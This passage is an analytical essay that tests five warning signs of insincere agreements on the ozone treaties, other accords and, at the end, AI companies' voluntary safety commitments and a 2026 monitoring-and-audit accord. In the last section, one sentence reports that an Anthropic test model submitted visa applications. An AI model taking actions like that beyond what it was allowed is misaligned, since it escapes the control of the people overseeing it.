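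| Postponed burdens | Warning: no controls at all | Partial warning: early freeze, but no cut before 1993 | No warning: rich countries end CFC use by 1996 |
| Vague targets | Warning: "appropriate measures" | No warning | No warning |
| Missing verification or enforcement | Warning | Partial warning: self-reported data and a trade ban on outsiders | Partial warning: a procedure with penalties, but no inspections |
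| Costless signals | Warning | Partial warning: demanding for some, easy for others | No warning for rich countries; joining stays cheap for those the Fund pays |
| Reviews that never bind | Warning | No warning on paper | No warning: the parties had used it twice |

The warnings fade as the regime improves. However, the scorer already knew the outcome, which may have made the partial warnings look milder. In a fair test, people who did not recognise the three texts would score them with the names removed.

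The table also greatly understates the improvement between 1987 and 1992. Going from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out was probably the most important change in the regime's history, but none of the five indicators measures the size of a cut. A precise, enforced and promptly reviewed treaty that cut CFCs by 10 percent could have scored nearly as well.

The Fund shows another weakness in the list. Joining is nearly free for a country whose costs the Fund covers, so membership reveals little about its commitment. But this matters less when an agreement gives even insincere members a reason to comply, as the regime did by paying these countries as they carried out the work.

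### Russia's missed deadline

The procedure faced its first serious test in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported that they would struggle to meet the protocol's limits. Russia mattered most because it still made CFCs on a large scale. All five were classed as developed countries, so their CFC limit was due to fall to zero in January 1996 and they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund.

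The parties used money and pressure together. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund outside the protocol, agreed to finance the conversion. According to Victor, the fund would pay only if the committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance, which let the committee review progress regularly. The parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, despite its objection. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late and with tens of millions of dollars in foreign support.

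Russia's case offers evidence for both sides of the argument over why states comply. Russia reported itself and lacked the money to comply, as the managerial view would predict. But the help depended on performance, and withholding it would have been an effective penalty. The same method would be harder to use on a rich country that refused to comply.

### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, then fell to nearly zero. The amount in the air should have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate. But in 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or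 25 percent, which suggested unreported new production.

In 2019 a group led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the increase to eastern China, where emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Most of what remained was leaking from old foam and equipment.

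The treaty's reporting system missed the cheating because it relies on governments' figures, which did not include the illegal production. Scientists detected it by measuring the air directly. The 1985 convention supports this kind of monitoring through its modest research duties, which call for "systematic observation" of the ozone layer, though the main monitoring networks are older than the convention. A reader who scores only the enforcement clauses would therefore underrate the regime's ability to detect a breach.

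Detection was still slow and incomplete. About six years passed between the start of the increase and the first report, and the stations could locate only around half of the extra emissions because large parts of the world had no suitable monitors nearby. The parties never suspended any of China's rights. Exposure was enough in this case, probably because the firms were breaking Chinese law and the Chinese government had little interest in protecting them.

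### The recovery of the ozone layer

The parties' expert panels assess the ozone layer every four years. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO adds that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. The next assessment's summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

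The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend, because it depends heavily on the weather. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and its greatest loss of ozone, 36.7 million tons, was more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

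An exemption in the treaty is a more lasting problem. The amended protocol does not count chemicals that factories use up entirely as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent of this material would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that such emissions are holding back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the delay, to which space debris also contributes, could be as long as a decade and would push full recovery towards the 2070s. So even this treaty has a gap in what it verifies, and people later this century will bear the consequences.

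### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

The ozone layer is recovering because the world nearly stopped making the chemicals that destroy it. How much anyone can learn from the protocol's good scores on the indicators depends on whether the treaty caused that decline in production. If countries would have given up CFCs without it, the scores were incidental.

The best-known sceptics are the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler. In a 1997 article, they examined the cuts in CFC emissions that about 60 countries made between 1986 and 1989, before the protocol required any. They compared these cuts with a model in which each government acts alone and reduces emissions until cutting one more tonne would cost it more than its own citizens would gain. The cuts fitted the model reasonably well; richer countries, for example, tended to cut more. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the protocol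 might be largely symbolic, recording cuts that governments would have made anyway.

Ulrich Wagner re-examined the evidence in 2009 and found that the emissions data were largely estimated by their compilers, not collected. This is a serious problem for a statistical test. If a compiler estimates a country's emissions from, say, the size of its economy, a regression can show a relationship between the two that reflects the compiler's method and not the government's behaviour. Murdoch and Sandler defended their approach in a reply in the same journal.

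The timing weakens the original argument, however good the data are. Governments were negotiating limits from 1986 and signed them in 1987, so companies had reason to start cutting before the limits took effect. Early cuts could therefore be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein disagreed with Simmons and Hopkins over the same problem in the case of the IMF's rules. Even a perfect account of 1986 to 1989 could not explain why rich countries later cut to zero or why developing countries followed.

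Robin Mason and Timothy Swanson reached the opposite conclusion in 2003. They modelled how CFC use had changed with national income before the protocol took effect, allowing for the possibility that use would fall once countries became rich enough. They then projected that relationship forward. Actual use was much lower than the projection, and they credited the protocol with a large effect. But a model fitted to earlier years would not account for the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments would surely have responded to that discovery in some way without a treaty, so the gap between projected and actual use is probably larger than the protocol's own effect.

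In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. This shows how dangerous CFCs were, but like the climate projections that assume no policy, it does not describe what governments would have done without the protocol. On the Helm and Sprinz effectiveness score, the simulation would put the protocol close to 1, while Murdoch and Sandler's account would put its early years close to 0.

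A declaration made in London suggests that the treaty's design mattered more for some countries than for others. A record published by UNEP shows that thirteen governments, including those of Australia, Canada, West Germany and Sweden, announced that they would go further than the cuts everyone had just agreed. The treaty can hardly have forced these governments to act, since they wanted more than it required. It more likely influenced countries such as India, China and Russia, which made their cuts with outside money and by dates they had negotiated.

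### The easy-problem explanation

Another explanation for the protocol's success is that the problem was unusually easy to solve. Three circumstances helped, and Reinstein's account supports the first two.

When the talks began, industrialised countries accounted for almost all production and about 90 percent of consumption of the chemicals, and a small number of companies made most of the CFCs. Governments could watch and regulate those companies far more easily than everyone who burns coal, oil or gas. Chemical company staff sat behind Reinstein at some of the meetings and answered technical questions on the spot.

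Substitutes were also in sight. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be sold in volume within about five years if companies had the right incentives. The American and European positions partly followed commercial interests, since the British company ICI did not yet have its own substitutes. But the switch looked harder beforehand than it does in hindsight. The OECD quotes an account in which industries uniformly argued that no acceptable, economically viable alternatives existed. American case studies later found that many firms had replaced CFCs faster or more cheaply than predicted.

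Finally, the United States had an overwhelming interest in acting. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs and benefits of doing so, and most of the estimated benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths.

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US follows the protocol's limits alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
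| All parties follow the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

On these figures, the United States should have cut CFCs even if no other country did, as Murdoch and Sandler's theory would predict. But cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States at no extra cost, so it had good reason to want a treaty, a trade ban and a fund. The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about skin cancer many decades ahead, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that large errors would not change the conclusion.

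Few other countries had as strong an incentive. The extra ultraviolet radiation was greatest near the poles and most dangerous to people with light skin. Poor countries near the equator wanted cheap refrigeration, and the problem became easy for them only after others offered to pay.

The problem was therefore easy partly because of the protocol's design and partly for separate reasons. DuPont said its substitutes depended on incentives, and binding limits guaranteed it a market. Reinstein believes this signal to industry made possible the complete phase-out agreed in London. But negotiators could set early, precise deadlines only because they had some reason to think industry could meet them, and the trade ban worked because the chemicals and the goods containing them were easy to identify.

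Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties added to the protocol in 1992, helps to separate the effect of the protocol's design from the difficulty of the problem. It had the same voting rule, expert panels and non-compliance procedure as CFCs, but strawberry and tomato growers in the United States had no substitute they considered good enough. The rules required rich countries to cut use to 30 percent of the 1991 level by 2003 and to zero by 2005, except for "critical uses". For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions worth more than a third of its 1991 level, so its allowance rose in the year when it should have reached zero. Progress was slower than with CFCs and the exemptions were larger, but American farmers phased out most of these uses over the following decade.

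The comparison uses only one chemical, methyl bromide, which also differed from CFCs in other ways, including the political influence of farmers. The comparison suggests that good design helped with both chemicals and that the ease of replacing CFCs explains much of the speed of their phase-out.

### What one success can calibrate

The Vienna Convention showed all five warning signs but still led to a working treaty within two years, so a full set of warning signs in a first agreement does not prove that it is a shadow solution. The ozone regime also shows that a binding review is possible among governments that disagree, and that a treaty can work without inspections when outsiders can measure the result.

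The Montreal Protocol is a single case, so it cannot show how often the indicators are right. Observing one successful agreement with a binding review is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true share of such reviews among successful agreements as low as 5 percent. Scoring the regime at three dates does not provide three independent cases, because the same governments wrote each version to improve the last.

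Researchers also cannot tell from one regime which of its features mattered. The trade ban, the Fund, the expert panels and the voting rule were introduced within five years of each other, alongside new substitutes and alarming findings about ozone loss over Antarctica. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare regimes that had only some of these features, including regimes that failed.

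The most useful comparison for a first agreement is the 1992 climate convention. Like the Vienna Convention, it combined a general aim with research, reporting and regular meetings, and it would have set off most of the same warnings. Someone applying the indicators at that stage could not have distinguished the two. They diverged only in later rounds, when the ozone negotiators tightened their limits and the climate negotiators gave theirs up.

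## How reliable are the five indicators together?

Any diagnostic test produces two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the reader mistakes a genuine commitment for a shadow solution, as someone scoring the Vienna Convention in 1985 would probably have done. In a miss, the reader mistakes a shadow solution for a genuine commitment.

Both mistakes do harm. After a miss, the public relaxes while the problem grows. A false alarm can deprive a promising agreement of the support it needs to improve. Hourdequin has a similar worry about Gardiner's analysis of the Paris Agreement. She thinks it is accurate but so pessimistic that it could become self-fulfilling. Some of her students accepted his diagnosis and then concluded that climate policy has no room for ethics and must rely on self-interest.

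The probability above which a reader should treat an agreement as a shadow solution depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a shadow solution does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the harms are reversed, it is 80 percent.

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured how often the five indicators appear in either kind of agreement, so this calculation uses invented figures. Suppose each indicator appears in 80 percent of shadow solutions and 40 percent of genuine commitments. Each warning then doubles the odds that an agreement is a shadow solution:

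odds after *n* independent warnings = odds before × (0.8 ÷ 0.4)ⁿ

Warnings are independent if, among agreements of the same kind, the presence of one doesn't change how likely the others are. If each warning doubles the odds, a reader who starts at even odds and finds five independent warnings ends at 32 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. But if the five always occur together, the other four add nothing to the first, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If they fall into three independent groups, and the warnings within each group always occur together, the odds are 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

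The starting odds also matter. Someone who believes that only one agreement in five is a shadow solution starts at odds of 1 to 4. Five independent warnings raise the probability to 89 percent, but five that always occur together raise it only to 33 percent.

A missing warning is also evidence that a commitment is genuine. On these figures, 20 percent of shadow solutions and 60 percent of genuine commitments lack any given indicator, so each absence divides the odds of a shadow solution by three. If the odds start even, an agreement with three independent warnings and two absences has odds of 8 to 9 of being a shadow solution, or a probability of 47 percent. Three warnings out of five therefore barely change the initial estimate of 50 percent.

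A reader who wants a simple rule has to decide how many warnings are enough to call an agreement a shadow solution. The table shows the error rates, assuming the indicators are independent.

| Warnings needed | Shadow solutions missed | Genuine commitments condemned |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Under 0.1% | 92% |
| At least 3 | 6% | 32% |
| At least 4 | 26% | 9% |
| All 5 | 67% | 1% |

If the indicators always occur together, every rule misses 20 percent of shadow solutions and wrongly flags 40 percent of genuine commitments.

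Each warning may raise the odds by less than the assumed factor of two. In Hoffman's review of treaty studies, missing enforcement clauses were only about 1.7 times as common in the fields without measurable effects as in the field where treaties worked. The early results of the 2022 biodiversity framework showed no advantage for numerical targets.

### Why the warning signs occur together

Some of the indicators partly cause one another. An inspector can't verify a vague promise, and a reviewer has no standard to apply to it. If the whole burden falls due in 30 years, there is nothing to enforce before then. A promise with no early burden, no clear content and no penalty requires no sacrifice to make, almost by definition, so the fourth indicator largely repeats the first three.

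The indicators can also share a cause. A government that rejects outside control will usually resist inspectors, penalties and binding reviews, and if negotiators need consensus, its objections can weaken several parts of the text at once. A scorer who already distrusts an agreement may add to the overlap, because they are likely to decide each doubtful case against it.

Negotiators sometimes trade one indicator for another. They may accept a precise target because it falls due late, or a penalty because the target is easy. So the five indicators don't always occur together, but they overlap enough to make the 97 percent figure far too high. A more reasonable guess is that they are worth two or three independent pieces of evidence, which would put the probability between 80 and 89 percent at even starting odds, if the invented rates were right.

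### Five agreements compared

The table applies the indicators to five agreements. A "partly" counts as half a warning.

| | Vienna, 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | Kyoto | Paris | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed burdens | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vague targets | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Missing verification or enforcement | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
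| Costless signals | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews that never bind | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| What followed | A working protocol two and a half years later | Near-complete phase-out of CFCs | Little effect on global emissions | Goals far out of reach, effect disputed | A secret Soviet weapons programme |

The Vienna Convention has the worst score, but it was followed by one of the most successful agreements, the Montreal Protocol. One defence of the low score is that the convention itself required almost nothing, and that the protocol deserves the credit for what came later. The verdict therefore depends on whether a reader judges a single text or the whole series of agreements it belongs to.

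Kyoto poses the opposite problem. It did little about global emissions, but it has only half as many warnings as the Vienna Convention, so a reader who required three warnings to reject an agreement would have accepted it as genuine. Some of its scores also depend on when the reader scores it. Its penalty looked respectable in 2001, but much less so after Canada left without paying anything.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that the first indicator fits some problems badly. Members had nine months to destroy any stocks, so the treaty postponed nothing. But a ban takes effect at once whether or not governments intend to obey it, and a government with no weapons gives up nothing on the first day. Giving the treaty a single score also hides the difference between the United States, which had already renounced these weapons, and the Soviet Union, which had not.

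The Paris score can't count as a success for the indicators, because they come from Gardiner's criticisms of Paris and so Paris was bound to score badly. Those criticisms also draw on Kyoto, which rules out that case too. Of the three remaining cases, one is a false alarm, one is correct, and one depends on the member.

Nobody can calculate error rates from these five cases, because they are not a random sample and the scorer knew how each one turned out. All five are famous and well documented, and four concern the ozone layer or the climate. For a proper test, researchers would draw agreements at random from a treaty database. One group would score the original texts with the names removed, and another would judge how the agreements turned out. To detect a difference as large as 80 versus 40 percent on a single indicator, researchers would need about two dozen shadow solutions and two dozen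 genuine commitments. They would need many more to measure how much the indicators overlap.

### Can any agreement count against Gardiner's view?

Gardiner predicts that shadow solutions will become more active as the threat grows, so both weak action in the 1990s and stronger action in the 2030s fit his view. He even suggests that limited progress may work like "a piece of cheese on a string", keeping people who care about the climate engaged in a process that doesn't meet their concerns. A critic can reasonably ask what evidence he would accept against his theory.

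He has a partial answer, because he predicts the kind of action as well as the amount. He expects leaders who care mainly about people alive now to favour measures that pay off within those people's lifetimes.

For example, suppose a policy would impose a burden of 100 points on the present generation, bring it benefits worth 30 in its own lifetime, and bring later generations benefits worth 400. Leaders who count only their own generation would reject the policy because that generation would lose 70 points overall. If leaders adopted it and carried it out, that would be evidence against Gardiner. But if the benefits within their lifetime were worth 130, selfish and generous leaders would both adopt the policy, so we could infer nothing about their motives from its adoption.

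Even the Montreal Protocol is not a counterexample by this standard. By the American government's estimates, the benefits to the United States would have been about 65 times its costs even if it had been the only country to follow the limits. If only 2 percent of those benefits went to people already alive, the policy would still have paid for itself within their lifetimes.

Cheap clean energy could make the theory even harder to test. *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets* (Fritsch, 2026) reports the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf's argument that cutting emissions no longer requires a sacrifice from the present generation, because renewables now cost less than fossil fuels. If Moellendorf is right, strong climate action would not refute Gardiner's account of how people behave when generations' interests conflict, because the conflict would have faded in this case. So the theory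 is falsifiable in principle, but few real agreements are likely to provide a clean test.

A more immediate problem is that the old error rates will stop applying if shadow solutions become more active. Suppose each warning now appears in only 50 percent of shadow solutions instead of 80, and still in 40 percent of genuine commitments. Five independent warnings then give odds of about 3 to 1 that an agreement is a shadow solution, instead of 32 to 1. An agreement with no warnings would have a 29 percent chance of being a shadow solution, up from less than half a percent.

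### Copying the form of a good agreement

Makers of a shadow solution can deliberately speed up this change. Once they know what critics look for, they can add a number, a date, an annual report and a compliance committee. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful when people start aiming at it. A feature that exists on paper can mean little. Kyoto's penalty, for example, could not become legally binding without an amendment that governments never adopted.

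But copying a feature completely is different from copying its appearance. A government that gives an independent court the power to overrule its climate plan has bound itself, whatever its motive. The remedy is to score what a feature does, by checking, for example, whether the committee has ever ruled against anyone, whether donors have paid the money and whether the inspector can enter without an invitation. These facts take longer to collect than the wording of a treaty, and for a new agreement they don't exist yet. A good score on the day of signing therefore deserves less trust than a bad one, because an agreement's makers have a reason to fake only the good one.

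### Shadow solutions made in good faith

Design features are weak evidence of what negotiators intended, and decent people can produce a shadow solution. Hourdequin describes several habits that lead them to do so. In what she calls the handoff approach, a speaker tells young people how bad the climate crisis is, then says that their generation can solve it. The speaker may mean this as encouragement, but it leaves the work to people who don't yet have power. In "there is no alternative" thinking, officials who value both the future and the present way of life settle the conflict between the two by declaring change impossible.

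This objection isn't decisive, because the indicators aren't supposed to detect lies. Someone can identify a shadow solution by comparing what an agreement does with what its makers announced, without knowing whether they were sincere. The comparison doesn't justify calling any of them dishonest.

Intentions still matter for choosing a remedy. In *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, Di Paola (2013) asks whether moral corruption is a fault of understanding or of will. Gardiner mostly treats it as the former. His example is John Dashwood in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, who promises his dying father that he will provide for the women of the family, then lets his wife talk him out of it. Di Paola objects that Dashwood had made a promise, but individuals have made none to future generations. If their duties are unclear, he argues, their failure is closer to weakness of will. The objection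 has less force against governments, which did promise in 1992 to protect the climate for future generations.

Public criticism may correct a mistake that negotiators have talked themselves into. Early deadlines and penalties are more useful when negotiators know what they should do but keep putting it off.

Di Paola also points out that governments may owe their first duty to living citizens, so a short horizon isn't obviously wrong. That could excuse a government for choosing a modest policy, but not for claiming that the policy will protect people centuries from now.

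### Empty institutions and placebo policies

Two political scientists proposed related concepts in 2020. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, Radoslav Dimitrov argued that governments sometimes design international institutions not to deliver. These bodies lack the power to make or carry out policy. They hide the failure of negotiations and, by taking the place of a real institution, reduce the pressure to create one. His examples include the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up after years of failing to agree on a forest treaty, and the Copenhagen Accord on climate change.

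Allan McConnell wrote about placebo policies, which governments adopt mainly to show that they are doing something. They arise from what he calls policy traps. Bandau's *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle* quotes his definition of a policy trap, in which a government is under pressure to address a problem but has little capacity to do so. McConnell argues that a placebo is often the least risky way out. His main example is the British "Drugs Tsar" whom Tony Blair's government appointed in 1998. Tenbensel's *Placebo policies won’t fix crises* compares such a policy to a doctor saying "take this, you’ll feel better afterwards".

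| Concept | What it identifies | What to look for | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow solution | An answer to a narrower problem than the one its makers announce | Who benefits, and when, compared with the stated aim | No |
| Empty institution | An international institution that governments design not to deliver | Missing powers, and signs that governments left them out deliberately | Yes |
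| Placebo policy | A visible response that leaves the causes of a problem alone | Strong pressure to act, little capacity, and a response aimed at the pressure | Yes, since its main use is to show action |

Drafting history is useful evidence that an institution is empty. For example, negotiators deleted the word "fulfill" from the Paris Agreement's provisions on national pledges, according to another article by Dimitrov that Gardiner cites. But the agreement is not fully empty, because it requires countries to submit plans and reports.

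A policy can be a shadow solution without being an empty institution or a placebo. Imagine a treaty that commits rich countries to build sea walls designed to last forty years. It sets yearly targets, pays for inspectors, fines countries that fall behind and tightens the targets after each review. The walls protect people now in middle age from flooding. If governments announced this treaty as the solution to climate change, it would be a shadow solution, but it would show none of the five indicators.

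The five indicators are therefore better at detecting weak agreements than agreements aimed at the wrong problem. To detect the second kind, a reader also has to ask who benefits and when. These questions will matter more if Gardiner is right that shadow solutions are becoming more active.

### Ordinary diplomacy or economic structure?

The commentaries on Gardiner's 2026 article offer two other explanations of weak agreements, and each affects what the indicators can show.

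Shahar and Schmidtz think global diplomacy normally produces weak agreements. Leaders change, so one government gets credit for a promise that a later one has to keep. They doubt that a stronger legal text would help much. The UN Charter forbids wars of aggression, but when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other governments treated their response as a choice, and none wanted to fight Russia. Shahar and Schmidtz attribute the Montreal Protocol largely to new refrigeration technology, which had already made cooperation cheaper, and to American companies that wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules.

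This objection weakens the indicators more than any other. If it is right, sincere governments will also produce vague, unenforced and backloaded agreements. Suppose each warning appears in 70 percent of genuine commitments instead of 40, and still in 80 percent of shadow solutions. Even five independent warnings then give odds of only about 2 to 1 that an agreement is a shadow solution.

Gardiner replies that he takes no position on whether diplomacy normally fails. He regards today's diplomacy as closer to a symptom than a cause, because many people see the UN climate process as a front for narrower interests. He notes that Shahar and Schmidtz accept the Montreal Protocol as a success, so they can't think failure is inevitable. But he agrees that someone has to separate the failures his theory explains from ordinary ones. He points to his evidence on Kyoto and Paris and leaves the wider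 comparison for another occasion.

Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing agreements on problems that mostly harm people not yet born with agreements on equally expensive problems that harm people now, among similar numbers of countries. If both groups of agreements were equally weak, ordinary diplomacy would be the better explanation. If the agreements on future harms were weaker, Gardiner would have evidence that his critics can't easily explain.

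Fritsch accepts Gardiner's analysis but thinks it is incomplete without "economic corruption". Governments depend on private companies for taxes, investment and jobs, and companies can threaten to move if regulation becomes too strict. He cites the geographer Brett Christophers, who argues that investors follow profit rather than price, so they may keep funding fossil fuels even where renewables are cheaper. Fritsch also cites an IMF estimate of $7 trillion in fossil fuel subsidies in 2022, though most of that sum is damage not included in fuel prices rather than government spending.

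Gardiner and Fritsch disagree mainly about emphasis. Gardiner answers that his theory is necessary and central to the explanation but not sufficient, and he is willing to adopt Fritsch's term if it covers more than capitalism. Some of the most powerful fossil fuel producers are state-owned, and the Soviet bloc's planned economies had a poor environmental record. Fritsch himself quotes the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who conceded that many economic systems could pass burdens to later generations but thought capitalism made this worse.

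The difference between the two commentaries matters more to someone judging an agreement. If companies weakened a climate treaty to protect their profits, the treaty serves the limited concerns of people with power over policy, and it is a shadow solution if governments present it as more than that. If 190 governments couldn't agree on anything stronger, it may be an honest failure. The text could be identical in both cases, so a reader needs outside evidence, such as records of lobbying and of which governments asked for stronger terms.

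### How to use the indicators

A reader should choose several dates in advance and score the agreement at each one, to avoid picking a moment when it looks unusually good. Useful dates are the signing, the first deadline and the first review. Each score should cover what happens in practice as well as the text, since the text can stay the same after an institution stops working, as the WTO's appeals body did.

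For a first agreement, the direction of change is more informative than the starting score. The ozone regime went from five warnings in 1985 to one and a half in 1987, and to about half a warning by 1992. The climate regime went from two and a half under Kyoto to four and a half under Paris. But fewer warnings are a good sign only if the parties also have to do more. If negotiators add reporting rules but leave the targets unchanged, the score improves without the problem getting any smaller.

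The last step is to look for the feature that an insincere party would find hardest to fake. Suppose 60 percent of genuine commitments have this feature but only 5 percent of shadow solutions do. Finding it changes even odds to 12 to 1 in favour of a genuine commitment. Not finding it changes them to only about 2.4 to 1 in favour of a shadow solution, because many genuine commitments lack it too.

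In the Montreal Protocol, the best candidate is the rule that lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits for everyone. A government that planned to keep making CFCs would have taken a serious risk by accepting this rule, because other countries could vote to end its production, and leaving the treaty would have exposed it to the trade ban.

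## Do AI companies' safety commitments pass the test?

AI developers have made voluntary promises to governments and the public, which they can usually change on their own. No developer has accepted anything like the Montreal Protocol's voting rule.

Gardiner lists artificial intelligence among the plausible instances of his theory, and he acknowledges that some problems involve only some of the storms. AI fits the intergenerational storm less well than climate change does. AI companies' promises fall due within years, so the people who made them usually still run the company. A disaster could also harm those people and their families, whereas in Gardiner's simple model no group ever suffers from its own buck-passing. AI commitments also involve fewer parties. Six companies signed the main American accord of 2026, while nearly two hundred governments joined the Paris Agreement.

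The global storm fits better, because a company that slows down bears the whole loss but gets only part of the safety benefit. If six developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9 percent. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 4.9 percent. It falls by less if that company's customers and researchers move to its rivals, and it could even rise if the company was much more careful than they are.

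The short time scale also means that AI companies usually tie their promises to a condition rather than a distant date. They promise to act once a model becomes dangerous, and they usually judge for themselves when that has happened. Such a condition can put off a burden as effectively as a date 30 years away.

### Four sets of promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the text. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous flaws), report publicly on what the models can do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The commitments took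 effect at once but had no measures, auditor or penalty. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would already red-team their models before release, and that the text did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more signed later, were more demanding on paper. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether it has passed.

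Under most of the resulting company frameworks, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. A review changed what one company did in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. The frameworks also contain escape clauses. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

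The newest promise is the accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its "four layers of controls and audits". Each company must monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

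The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The article appeared on 6 December, before either of the companies' deadlines.

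The table scores the four on the same basis as the earlier agreements.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Company frameworks | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed burdens | No | Partly: the stop rule depends on a threshold | Partly: same reason | Partly: a date for hiring auditors, none for their findings |
| Vague targets | Yes | Partly: each company sets its thresholds | Partly | Partly: named companies and dates, undefined standards |
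| Missing verification or enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes: some outside review, no penalties | Yes: auditors, no penalties |
| Costless signals | Yes | Yes | Partly: some safeguards are expensive | Yes |
| Reviews that never bind | Yes | Yes | Partly: the company's own tests can trigger safeguards | Partly: the board must see that problems are fixed |
| Warnings | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

These scores are close to those of the Biological Weapons Convention and somewhat better than the Paris Agreement's. The Vienna Convention scored worse than Paris, so the totals alone are not enough to condemn the companies. But five of the 2026 accord's six signatories had already joined the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing, so the accord is not a first step. It adds hiring dates and a board committee, but the auditors report to that committee, and the reported terms include no duty to publish the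 auditors' findings.

The agreement's enforcement is also weak. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it, although Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The government has since put some pressure on them. After one of Anthropic's test models submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), the White House task force took its first "action". It told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This warning could work as an informal penalty if companies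 believe it.

Several observers doubt that the promises require much that is new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had previously promised to. The law firm Jones Walker makes a similar point about a voluntary scheme of June 2026 for reviewing models before release, saying that the developers most likely to volunteer already run such evaluations. Slaughter and May made the same complaint in 2023. Like a climate pledge that restates existing plans, such a promise is useful only if breaking it has a consequence.

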